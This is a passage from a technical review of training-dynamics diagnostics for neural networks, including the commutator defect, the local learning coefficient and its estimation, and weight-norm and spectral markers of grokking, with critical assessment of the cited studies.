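The cosine between successive gradients takes nearly as little compute, since it requires only the previous gradient. On the quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, starting at distance 1 from the minimum along each eigenvector, the cosine between the first two gradients is 0.98 at a learning rate of 0.04 and −0.96 at 0.06. The sign flips when the sharpness passes $1/\eta$, because the steps then start to overshoot the minimum. This is half the stability limit, so a switch from positive to negative cosine warns of the edge of stability before training reaches it. Batch noise makes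 the switch harder to detect by pulling the cosine toward zero. If $N$ equals $\|g\|^2$, a cosine of −0.96 becomes about −0.48.

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) proposes a more elaborate gradient signal. The method places the weights on a random graph, and every weight with an unusually large gradient passes 30 per cent of it to its neighbours, which may then exceed the threshold themselves. The size of the largest cascade grows as a power $D$ of the number of weights. Wang found $D = 0.90$ before the transition, 1.20 after it and 0.99 for random gradients. But estimating $D$ requires pooling networks of several sizes, so it cannot be measured for a single run. The task was a logical function of two inputs, with only four possible cases and no separate test set, so the transition was not grokking in the usual sense. Wang is the study's only author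 and also wrote the companion study that provides the support from a standard grokking task.

### The commutator defect

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, proposes a marker of grokking that does not use the Hessian. From the current weights, one takes a gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, and repeats this from the same starting point in the opposite order. If $\theta_{AB}$ and $\theta_{BA}$ are the two results, the commutator defect is

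$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\|\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA}\|}{\|\eta g_A\|\,\|\eta g_B\|} \approx \frac{\|H_B g_A - H_A g_B\|}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}.$$

If the loss has no curvature, the order of the steps makes no difference and the defect is zero. Each measurement needs four forward and backward passes. Xu takes the median of nine measurements and declares an onset when the median exceeds both 20 and ten times its early level.

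The main test used small transformers with about 290,000 parameters, trained on six arithmetic operations modulo 97. The networks eventually generalised on four of them. In all 12 runs on those four operations (three seeds each), the onset came 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90 per cent. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) extends the test to SCAN, in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and to Dyck, in which it tracks the nesting depth of brackets.

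| Experiment | Runs | Generalised | Onset detected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic, one learning rate | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| SCAN, five learning rates | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| Dyck, six learning rates | 16 | 15 | 14 in the text, 15 in the list of runs |

One SCAN run generalised without a detected onset. Xu also trained all six arithmetic operations at six learning rates with three seeds, for 108 runs. The four operations that generalise account for 72 of these, but the lead-time analysis includes only the 43 runs with a detectable onset.

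False alarms are a bigger problem. On the two operations that never generalised, the defect still grew to between 30 and 50 times its early level, past the tenfold threshold. It grew by more than 500 times in the runs that did generalise, but Xu acknowledges that the two groups overlap early and can be told apart only in retrospect. The later study reports no false positives among six control runs, but by this it means that none of them generalised. For a detector, the relevant count is how many of the controls had an onset.

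The consistent ordering is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any event that happens early in every run will precede grokking. In the Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001, the onset came at step 200 for all three seeds, but the runs reached sustained accuracy of 98 per cent at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The onset step therefore could not be used to predict which seed would generalise first.

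Xu's scaling law has the same weakness. It relates the lead time (the grokking step minus the onset step) to the grokking step itself, so the two quantities are nearly equal whenever the onset is early. For the 11 SCAN runs, Xu fits a power law with exponent 1.18 and an $R^2$ of 0.990. Replacing every measured onset with step 1,000 gives almost as good a fit, with an exponent of 1.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.985. The lead also depends on the definition of grokking. With a threshold of 95 per cent instead of 98, the leads for the same three Dyck settings drop from 2,700, 4,200 and 7,300 steps to 400, 1,200 and 800.

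The defect can also grow because the gradients shrink. Each term in the numerator contains one gradient and the denominator contains two, so near a minimum with fixed curvature, halving the distance to it doubles the defect. A network that has memorised its training set may therefore show a growing defect with no change in the loss surface. Logging $\|g_A\|$ and $\|g_B\|$ with the defect would show how much of the growth comes from shrinking gradients.

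Xu's interventions give mixed support. Removing the part of the gradient outside the main directions of weight movement delayed or prevented generalisation on all three tasks, but on modular arithmetic, restricting the gradient entirely to random directions also prevented it. Pushing the weights along the commutator direction had no effect on modular arithmetic in 27 runs, halved the time to generalise on Dyck, and stopped the network from generalising within its training budget on SCAN. Xu is the sole author of both studies, and neither has been independently replicated.

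### What a curvature boundary means

The break-even point depends on the learning rate, which the experimenter chooses. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit. With a small enough learning rate, the sharpness never reached the limit, but the network still learned its task, in 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. The edge of stability is therefore a regime of the optimiser, and a network can learn the same task without entering it.

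Sharpness can also change while the network's outputs stay the same. For example, consider the model $f(x) = abx$ with weights $a$ and $b$ and loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. Every pair with $ab = 1$ computes the same function and has zero loss, but the sharpness there is $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 at $(1, 1)$ and about 100 at $(10, 0.1)$. Deeper networks allow similar rescaling between layers, so a jump in sharpness does not imply a change in what the network can do. Cohen and colleagues explicitly make no claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation.

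Training the same network at two learning rates helps to distinguish boundaries caused by the optimiser from those that reflect learning. A boundary caused by the optimiser should move to where the sharpness reaches the limit set by the new learning rate, while one that reflects learning should stay near the same value of $\eta t$, the learning rate times the number of steps, provided that the smaller steps follow roughly the same path. The test works best when each run keeps its learning rate constant, because sharpness tends to follow the schedule and a cut in the rate can itself create a boundary.

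Curvature statistics can also miss a real change. The largest Hessian eigenvalue measures curvature only in the sharpest direction, so it may stay the same when the network reorganises along flat directions. In the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, Hessian statistics missed three of the four stage boundaries.

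## The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures degeneracy, or how freely the weights can move near a minimum while the loss barely rises. For the model $f(x) = abx$, sharpness varies along the curve $ab = 1$, but the LLC is 1/2 at every point on it. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Hoogland and colleagues use changes in the LLC to divide neural network training into stages.

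### Volume near a minimum

Each loss in the table depends on two weights and has a minimum of zero at the origin. The middle columns give the area of the region where the loss is below a threshold $\epsilon$.

| Loss | Area below $\epsilon$ | At $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ | At $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\epsilon$ | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 | 1 |
| $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ | $3.71\,\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.037 | 0.0037 | 1/2 |
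| $w_1^2 w_2^4$, weights between −1 and 1 | $8\epsilon^{1/4} - 4\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.76 | 0.25 | 1/4 |

The LLC is the exponent of $\epsilon$ in the leading term. When the threshold drops by a factor of 100, the area shrinks by a factor of 100 for $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ but only by a factor of about 3 for $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which has the most degenerate minimum of the three. The Hessian at the origin is zero for both $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ and $w_1^2 w_2^4$, so no curvature statistic measured there can distinguish them.

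For a network, let $\ell$ be the population loss, the average over the whole data distribution, and let $w^*$ be a minimum of $\ell$ within a small ball $B$. As $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the volume of nearby low-loss parameters behaves as

$$V(\epsilon) = \mathrm{Vol}\{w \in B : \ell(w) \le \ell(w^*) + \epsilon\} \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda(w^*)}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m(w^*)-1}.$$

Here $\lambda(w^*)$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m(w^*)$ is the multiplicity, a whole number that equals 1 in the three examples. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) give an equivalent interpretation in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Each time the loss tolerance around the minimum is halved, it takes about $\lambda$ more bits to specify parameters within that tolerance.

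In simple cases, the LLC is a sum of contributions from each weight. A weight on which the loss depends quadratically contributes 1/2, however steep or shallow the quadratic is. A weight with quartic dependence contributes 1/4, and an unused weight contributes nothing. A non-degenerate minimum in $d$ dimensions therefore has an LLC of $d/2$, and a degenerate minimum has a lower LLC.

The size of the ball can affect the coefficient when minima of different kinds lie close together. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that widening the ball can never raise the coefficient. For example, the loss $(w_1-1)^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)^4$ has an LLC of 1/2 at the point $(1, 0)$, but the low-loss volume in a ball wide enough to include the origin shrinks with exponent 1/4.

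### The free energy formula

In Bayesian inference, one starts with a prior probability distribution $\varphi$ over the weights and updates it on $n$ examples. The updated distribution, called the posterior, gives a neighbourhood $W^*$ of a minimum a probability proportional to $\int_{W^*} e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$, where $\ell_n$ is the average loss on those examples. Minus the logarithm of this integral is the free energy, so a neighbourhood with low free energy has high probability. Watanabe's formula gives the free energy for large $n$:

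$$F_n(W^*) \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the LLC at $w^*$, and the terms left out grow no faster than $\log\log n$. The first term increases with loss and the second with complexity. Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, a complex but accurate solution eventually has lower free energy than a simpler, less accurate one. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and solution B has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30. With 10,000 examples, A's free energy is about 84 lower than B's, counting only these two terms, so almost all the probability lies near A. The two free energies are equal at about 19,800 examples. The odds shift from 100 to 1 in favour of A to 100 to 1 in favour of B within a window of only about 1,000 examples around that point.

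Plotted against $n$, the LLC of the favoured solution would stay at 10, then jump to 30 and stay there. Hoogland and colleagues expect the LLC to change more gradually during training, with brief pauses while the network is near one solution. They place stage boundaries at these pauses, so their stages are the periods when the LLC is changing, whereas the Bayesian curve is mostly flat.

The formula's extension from Bayesian inference to gradient descent remains unproved, and training steps replace the number of examples in it only by analogy. Lau and colleagues state that the LLC's influence on which solution is favoured has been established theoretically only for Bayesian learning, although they suspect that it also applies to stochastic gradient descent. The two leading terms also explain only part of what happens in training. They predict moves to solutions with lower loss and higher LLC,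 but Hoogland and colleagues found stages in which the LLC fell. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would lower the free energy, but then the posterior should never have favoured the more complex solution.

Some evidence supports the analogy. In 2023, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found that small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, switch abruptly between encoding schemes under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent, and that the estimated LLC changes at the switch. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues tested the trade-off between loss and complexity more directly. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters to solve regression problems from examples in the input, drawing each sequence from one of $M$ fixed problems. A network can apply ridge regression, which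 is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients and works on any problem. It can also memorise the $M$ problems and average them, weighted by how well each fits the examples, which gives a lower training loss.

When $M$ was between 16 and 128, the networks first approached ridge regression and later specialised in the memorised problems. When $M$ was 362 or more, they adopted ridge regression and kept it. The estimated LLC of the memorising networks rose with $M$ and passed that of the ridge solution around the values of $M$ at which networks began to approach ridge regression first, which is consistent with the formula. However, the formula also predicts that the networks always end up at the more accurate solution, and for large $M$ they never did. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, insufficient training and a real difference between Bayesian inference and gradient descent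 as possible reasons. They estimated the LLC only for fully trained networks, so the study supports the trade-off but does not test whether plateaus mark stage boundaries.

### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can compute the volume of low-loss parameters in millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises under small random movements of the weights. Watanabe had shown that if one flattens the posterior by multiplying the loss term by $\beta = 1/\log n$, the average of $n\ell_n(w)$ matches the free energy in its first two terms, $n\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n$. Subtracting $n\ell_n(w^*)$ and dividing by $\log n$ leaves $\lambda$:

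$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big] - \ell_n(w^*)\Big), \qquad w \sim p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\Big).$$

The term with $\gamma$ pulls the samples toward $w^*$ instead of confining them to a ball. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this version has the same coefficient as the ball version under suitable conditions on $\gamma$.

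To draw the samples they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is ordinary small-batch training with added noise and the tether. A chain starts at the checkpoint and repeats the update

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla\ell_m(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\Big) + \mathcal{N}(0, \varepsilon),$$

where $\ell_m$ is the loss on a batch of $m$ examples and $\varepsilon$ is the step size. The average loss along the chain, minus the loss at the checkpoint, gives the estimate.

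For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with batches of $m = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. They report $\gamma$ as 100 in the text but 200 in the list of settings. They replaced $n\beta = n/\log n$ with $m/\log m$, about 21.7, because the original value requires very small steps and long chains when $n$ is large. They also reused the same random noise at every checkpoint, which smooths the LLC curve with little effect on its shape.

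Chains can fail in three ways. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate diverges. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the chain ends before it settles. If the tether is too weak, the chain moves to a region with lower loss. Plotting the running estimate along each chain helps reveal all three. Settings that work at the end of training may fail at earlier checkpoints, so Hoogland and colleagues also checked theirs on some of those.

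The best evidence that estimates of the coefficient are accurate comes from deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity between them. Theory gives the exact coefficients for these networks, and Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched them in networks with up to 100 million parameters. No exact values are known for transformers, so only comparisons between estimates made under similar conditions are meaningful.

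The estimate also depends on curvature, although the LLC itself does not. If the loss is quadratic with curvature $a$ along some direction, the sampling distribution is Gaussian and that direction contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta a}{n\beta a + \gamma}$$

to the estimate. The contribution approaches 1/2 only when $a$ is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$, which is 4.6 with $\gamma = 100$ and the other settings of the language model. For the model $f(x) = abx$, the estimate would be about 0.15 at $(1, 1)$ and 0.48 at $(10, 0.1)$, although the LLC is 1/2 at both. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions whose curvature exceeds a threshold, and it can rise when the network merely sharpens.

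### Checkpoints that are not minima

The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum, and a checkpoint in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator anyway and report stable results when the tether is strong enough. They suggest that the estimate might describe some other landscape in which the checkpoint is a critical point, but they do not settle the question.

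The estimate is too low when the loss still slopes at the checkpoint. If the loss near the checkpoint is a plane with gradient $g$, the chain slides downhill until the tether stops it, and the estimate is $-(n\beta)^2\|g\|^2/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 100$, a gradient of length 1 lowers the estimate by 4.7. A stronger tether reduces this error but raises the curvature threshold, so fewer directions count toward the estimate.

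Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, measured the effect in five small networks that learned to classify handwritten digits. The first three rows of the table use the mean loss along the chains and differ only in the loss Cai subtracted. The last two rows use the variance of the loss along the chain, multiplied by $(n\beta)^2$. This quantity also converges to the LLC under the theory's conditions and needs no reference loss.

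| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, minus the checkpoint's loss (standard) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Mean, minus the lowest loss on the chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Mean, minus the lowest loss near the final checkpoint | 4,322 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected for batch noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The standard estimate is strongly negative at first, which is impossible for an LLC, and then rises. The other two mean-based estimates fall throughout. Only the corrected variance falls and then rises, with its minimum between epochs 37 and 49, so a rule that looks for turning points would find a boundary there and none in the other rows. To correct for batch noise, Cai evaluated the loss on several batches at the same weights and subtracted the scatter between batches, which made up 77.5 per cent of the raw variance at epoch 40.

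The corrected curve is not necessarily right. A slope adds $(n\beta)^2\|g\|^2/\gamma$ to the variance, and the late rise disappeared when Cai removed the part of the loss that varies linearly with the weights. Cai treats the corrected variance as a diagnostic that depends on the strength of the tether, not as an LLC. The preprint has a single author, covers one kind of network and has not been independently replicated. It mainly casts doubt on stage boundaries early in training, when gradients are large.

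### The plateau rule

To find boundaries in the series of estimates, Hoogland and colleagues apply the plateau rule, looking for points where the slope of the smoothed curve is zero. They smooth the curve with a Gaussian process, a method that fits a smooth curve to noisy points by assuming that nearby points have similar values. They take the slope against the logarithm of the training step because the LLC changes more slowly as training proceeds.

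Where the curve flattens without reaching a peak or trough, a point counts as a boundary only if the absolute slope is below the tolerance and at a local minimum. Without the second condition, a flat stretch would produce a boundary at every checkpoint in it. Peaks and troughs fall at the same step whether time is measured in steps or log steps, but these other boundaries may move.

The rule handles smooth curves better than a constant-level changepoint detector does. For example, the curve $100 - 80\,t^{-1/3}$ has a slope of about $27\,t^{-1/3}$ against $\log t$. This slope shrinks steadily and has no local minimum before the end of the record, so the rule finds no boundary. A constant-level detector would cut the same curve into segments. Noise in the estimates is a greater risk, because it can create small peaks and troughs that survive the smoothing. Hoogland and colleagues did not include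 a null run, so the rule has no measured false-alarm rate.

### Stages of the two-layer language model

The language model has two layers of attention heads and 3.4 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. The rule found four boundaries. The learning rate was constant, so changes in it cannot have caused any of them.

| Stage | Steps | What changed |
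|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predictions approached bigram statistics |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | The model began to use word position and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form; the LLC fell |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and predictions late in a text improved |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The tests behind the last column are independent of the LLC. For stage 1, Hoogland and colleagues measured the distance between the model's predictions and the bigram frequencies in the training data, which was smallest near step 900. For stage 2, they set the position information to zero at each checkpoint, which hurt the model only from about step 900 onward. For stages 3 and 4, they used sequences of random tokens to measure how strongly each head attends to the previous token or to an earlier copy of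 the current token.

The match is good but not exact. Attention to the previous token kept rising through stage 4, and the heads that later formed the induction circuit had already begun to pass information to each other in stage 2. The researchers looked for changes after finding the stages, mostly with measures suggested by earlier work on induction heads, so they could have missed unfamiliar kinds of change or changes that left no plateau.

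All five training runs with different random seeds showed the first four stages. In three of them, the rule split stage 5 into smaller stages. The LLC estimates are noisiest late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from those extra boundaries.

A one-layer model also learned bigrams and began to use position at step 900, but step 900 was its second boundary. Its LLC had already dropped between steps 400 and 900, and the researchers did not investigate why. A one-layer model cannot form the two-layer induction circuit, so a fall in the LLC like the one in stage 3 does not by itself indicate that this circuit is forming.

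### Stages of the regression transformer

The other network is a 51,717-parameter transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps on synthetic sequences. Each sequence contains up to eight pairs $(x, y)$, with $y = \mathbf{t}\cdot x$ plus noise. The hidden vector $\mathbf{t}$ is new for every sequence, so the network has to infer it from the earlier pairs. The rule again gave four boundaries, at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000.

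In the first stage, the network learned to predict zero whatever the input, which is the best guess that ignores the earlier pairs. In the second, it learned to use those pairs. In the third and fourth stages, it kept improving on typical sequences but got worse when the inputs were much larger than usual, and the LLC fell. The researchers found no significant change in the fifth stage. All five seeds gave the same five stages with little variation. The learning rate rose until step 250,000 and then fell, but no boundary lies near that peak.

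The LLC fell in the third and fourth stages, perhaps partly because many of the weights that scale the channels in the network's final normalisation layer shrank almost to zero, although the recipe included no weight decay. If a channel's scale and bias are both exactly zero, the weights that read from it no longer affect the output, and each unused weight lowers the LLC by 1/2. Real weights are only close to zero, so Hoogland and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it accounts for the whole fall.

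The argument for using the LLC instead of the loss curve is weaker here than in the language model, because the loss curve clearly shows the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000.

### Comparison with the Hessian

Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues in the regression transformer but not in the language model. Early in the second stage, the Hessian statistics and the LLC rose together. From about step 20,000, the Hessian statistics fell while the LLC kept rising. Both fell at the start of the third stage, and the Hessian statistics began to rise again at about step 120,000. By their count, the Hessian statistics missed three of the four boundaries.

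This count treats the LLC's boundaries as correct, so it shows that the two statistics disagree, not which one is better. At about step 23,000, the network stopped getting better at using the later pairs in a sequence to refine its predictions, while it continued to improve on the early ones. The LLC rule finds no boundary there, but the curvature turned at step 20,000. The curvature may therefore reflect a change in behaviour that the LLC rule did not detect, although one coincidence in timing is weak evidence.

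### Single heads and changes in the data

An LLC for the whole network combines the effects of every component. In 2025, George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues introduced a refined LLC that covers one part of the network, such as a single attention head, or one kind of data. For a single head, the chain changes only that head's weights. With the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^4$, for example, the full LLC is 3/4, while the refined values are 1/2 for $w_1$ and 1/4 for $w_2$. In the full LLC, a fall in one head's coefficient can cancel a rise in another's, and separate curves would show both. However, applying the plateau rule to many more curves also makes it more likely to detect a boundary by chance.

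Susceptibilities use the same sampling to ask how a component responds when the mix of training data shifts slightly. Suppose the loss becomes $\ell + h\,\Delta\ell$, where $\Delta\ell$ is the effect of adding, say, a little more computer code. For any quantity $\phi$ measured along the chain, the rate of change of its average at $h = 0$ is

$$\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi] = -n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta\ell).$$

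One can therefore estimate the response from chains run on the original data, without training or sampling on the new mix. If $\phi$ is the loss when only one head's weights move, the result measures that head's sensitivity to code. A susceptibility comes from the same tethered chains as the LLC, so it depends on the same settings, and its relation to the structure of a minimum is just as uncertain at a checkpoint with a large gradient.

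## Weight norms and weight spectra

Weight norms and spectra are among the easiest statistics to log because they can be computed from the saved weights alone, without data or gradients. Estimating a local learning coefficient, by contrast, requires running sampling chains at every checkpoint. Most of the evidence on how well norms and spectra mark a stage boundary comes from grokking, where test accuracy independently shows when the transition happens.

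### Size and rank

The total weight norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, and it measures only how large the weights are. Rank statistics describe the shape of one weight matrix through its singular values $\sigma_i$. Dividing each squared singular value by their total gives a set of shares $p_i$, and the effective rank is

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

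A matrix with singular values 5, 5, 5 and 5 has the same Frobenius norm, 10, as one with singular values 9, 3, 3 and 1. In the first matrix, each singular value contributes a 0.25 share of the squared norm, and the effective rank is 4. In the second, the shares are 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. Their entropy is 0.65, so the effective rank is $e^{0.65} \approx 1.92$, and the matrix behaves roughly as if it had two equally strong directions. Other definitions of effective rank give different values.

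| Measure | Formula | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 9, 3, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | as above | 4 | 1.92 |
| Effective rank, unsquared | as above, with $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ | 4 | 3.08 |
| Participation ratio | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | 4 | 1.49 |
| Stable rank | $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$ | 4 | 1.23 |

A threshold chosen for one measure therefore does not carry over to another. None of the four depends on the overall scale of the weights, so doubling every weight doubles the norm but leaves all four measures unchanged.

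### The weight norm as a marker of grokking

Liu and colleagues proposed in Omnigrok that networks generalise when their weight norm lies in a moderate range, and that weight decay slowly brings it there. At learning rate $\eta$, decay of strength $\lambda$ alone would multiply the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, so the norm would fall to a fraction $f$ of its initial value after about $\ln(1/f)/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, a fall to 0.42 of the initial value would take about 870 steps. In practice it can take longer, because the gradient opposes the decay once smaller weights worsen the fit to the training data.

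The 0.42 figure comes from *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), which followed the norm in 20 training configurations. In the 14 with a real delay between memorising and generalising, the norm was always lower at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42. The paper conjectures a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5, but about a quarter of the ratios were above 0.54. In all 14 runs the norm fell steadily after memorisation, so its curve has no bend for a detector to find, and the norm would have been lower at any later step, whatever caused the network to generalise.

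Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the account by controlling the norm directly. They first let a small network learn addition modulo 59 with its norm unconstrained. Its norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 when it reached 90 per cent test accuracy, whether it trained on 30 or 65 per cent of the sums. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple $\rho$ of this value. The network grokked at every norm they tried, but the delay grew roughly as $e^{7.5\rho}$, so raising $\rho$ by 0.1 about doubled it. The norm therefore controls how quickly this network groks, but the network does not have to reach a particular norm to grok.

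The weight norm at grokking also depends on weight decay and the modulus. It was about 49, 55 and 63 at weight decay of 3, 1 and 0.3, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus increased from 29 to 97. A detector that uses a norm threshold would need a different one for each setting, and finding it requires observing grokking in that setting first. The relationship between weight norm and grokking also changes in networks with LayerNorm, which rescales the signals inside the network, because the size of the weights no longer determines the size of the output.

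Khanh and colleagues also collect evidence that networks can grok without a falling weight norm. Golechha saw networks grok on images and film reviews without weight decay while their weight norm rose. Notsawo and colleagues produced grokking with penalties on properties other than weight size, and the norm often grew as the network generalised.

The weight norm can also change a lot while the network's behaviour hardly changes. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, took a network that had already grokked the Dyck bracket-depth task and continued training it under four weight-decay settings. The norm was 40.4 with no decay, 15.3 with the original setting and 14.3 with double the original, but test accuracy stayed between 0.972 and 0.985. Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, model the norm as settling where weight decay balances optimiser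 noise, so a plateau in the norm may mark only that balance.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) used the weight norm as a detector, raising a flag when the norm fell below 75 per cent of its value at step 3,000. In eight runs on modular multiplication, the flag came 200 to 900 steps after test accuracy passed 95 per cent, with a mean lag of 450 steps. On a harder task, composing permutations of five objects, the flag came 12,600 steps before accuracy passed that level.

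Golwala takes the lag as a sign that grokking causes the norm to fall. But the lag depends on the threshold, which Golwala set after trying values on a single seed. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the flag would have come earlier on the same curves. This single-author study has not been independently replicated, and it sums the norms of the separate weight matrices instead of using the total norm defined above. Hu and colleagues used the norm in their hidden Markov models to tell fast seeds from slow ones, which does not require using it to determine when anything happened.

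### Heavy tails and the late loss of generalisation

A matrix of independent random numbers has a predictable spectrum. If $W$ has $N$ rows, $M$ columns and entries of variance $s^2$, then for large matrices the eigenvalues of $W^\top W/N$ lie between

$$s^2\big(1 - \sqrt{M/N}\big)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad s^2\big(1 + \sqrt{M/N}\big)^2.$$

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a 784 × 200 matrix the limits are $0.24s^2$ and $2.27s^2$. Training pushes some eigenvalues well past the upper limit, and the density of the large ones often falls off as a power law, $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, where $\lambda$ now stands for an eigenvalue. The heavy-tail exponent $\alpha$ is lower when a few directions dominate more strongly. The standard estimate from the $n$ eigenvalues above a cutoff $\lambda_{\min}$ is

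$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

A layer 200 units wide has only 200 eigenvalues. If 50 of them are in the tail, an estimate of $\alpha = 2$ has a standard error of about 0.14, not counting uncertainty about where the tail begins.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, measured $\alpha$ with WeightWatcher, a program that Martin wrote. The theory behind WeightWatcher predicts that a layer generalises best near $\alpha = 2$ and overfits below it. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay, far longer than usual. Test accuracy rose late, peaked at about a million steps and then fell, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this late drop in test accuracy anti-grokking. Their abstract describes a collapse to chance, but this network's test accuracy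 fell only to about 0.5, and chance with ten digits is 0.1.

Their main signal is the correlation trap. They look for traps by shuffling all the entries of a weight matrix, which should leave its spectrum within the random limits, and counting the eigenvalues that still lie far outside.

| Statistic | Before grokking | Peak test accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
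| $\alpha$, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Four other statistics did not identify the collapse: the norm, activation sparsity, weight entropy and circuit complexity. Activation sparsity, the share of neurons that are nearly inactive, kept rising through the collapse much as it had before, and the measures of weight entropy and circuit complexity showed no distinct change. Prakash and Martin call $\alpha$ an early warning, but they also report that it fell below 2 just after the accuracy dropped, while the traps appeared at the onset.

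The traps also appeared in a run with weight decay, two in the first layer and one in the second, but test accuracy fell only slightly in that run. A detector based on traps would have raised an alarm over a minor decline. In a transformer trained on modular addition, traps again marked the collapse, but $\alpha$ rose instead of falling, from about 2 to 3.1 in one fit. A rule that waits for $\alpha$ to fall below 2 would have missed the collapse.

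Shuffling changes only the arrangement of a matrix's entries, so a trap depends on the distribution of individual weights. For example, if the entries of a 784 × 200 matrix have a mean of $0.2s$ instead of zero, the shuffled matrix has an eigenvalue near $9s^2$, about four times the upper limit. Logging the mean weight and largest weight of each layer might therefore give much the same warning. Prakash and Martin also found many layers with $\alpha$ below 2 in two open language models from OpenAI, but did not test whether those layers harm performance.

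### The spectrum of recent updates

The singular values of a weight matrix describe where the network is. The spectrum of its recent updates describes how it is moving. Let $\delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$ be the change in the weights at step $t$. For a window of the last $w$ updates, the Gram matrix contains their inner products:

$$G_{ij} = \langle \delta_i, \delta_j \rangle.$$

With a window of 20, this is a 20 × 20 matrix regardless of network size, but building it requires storing 20 sets of updates. Its eigenvalues $g_1 \ge g_2 \ge \dots$ show how the movement is divided among directions, and the statistic of interest is the gap $g_2 - g_3$.

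*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) reports that this gap shrinks sharply when a network groks. The networks were small transformers like those in Xu's tests of the commutator defect, trained on the same six operations modulo 97. Xu built the Gram matrix from the attention weights alone and ran three seeds per condition. With a weight decay of 1, the networks generalised on four of the operations, and the controls were not meant to generalise.

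| Condition | Runs | Runs with a gap decline | Mean decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four operations that grok, weight decay 1 | 12 | 12 | 40 times |
| The same four, no weight decay | 12 | 0 | 1.2 times |
| Two operations that do not grok, weight decay 1 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 times |
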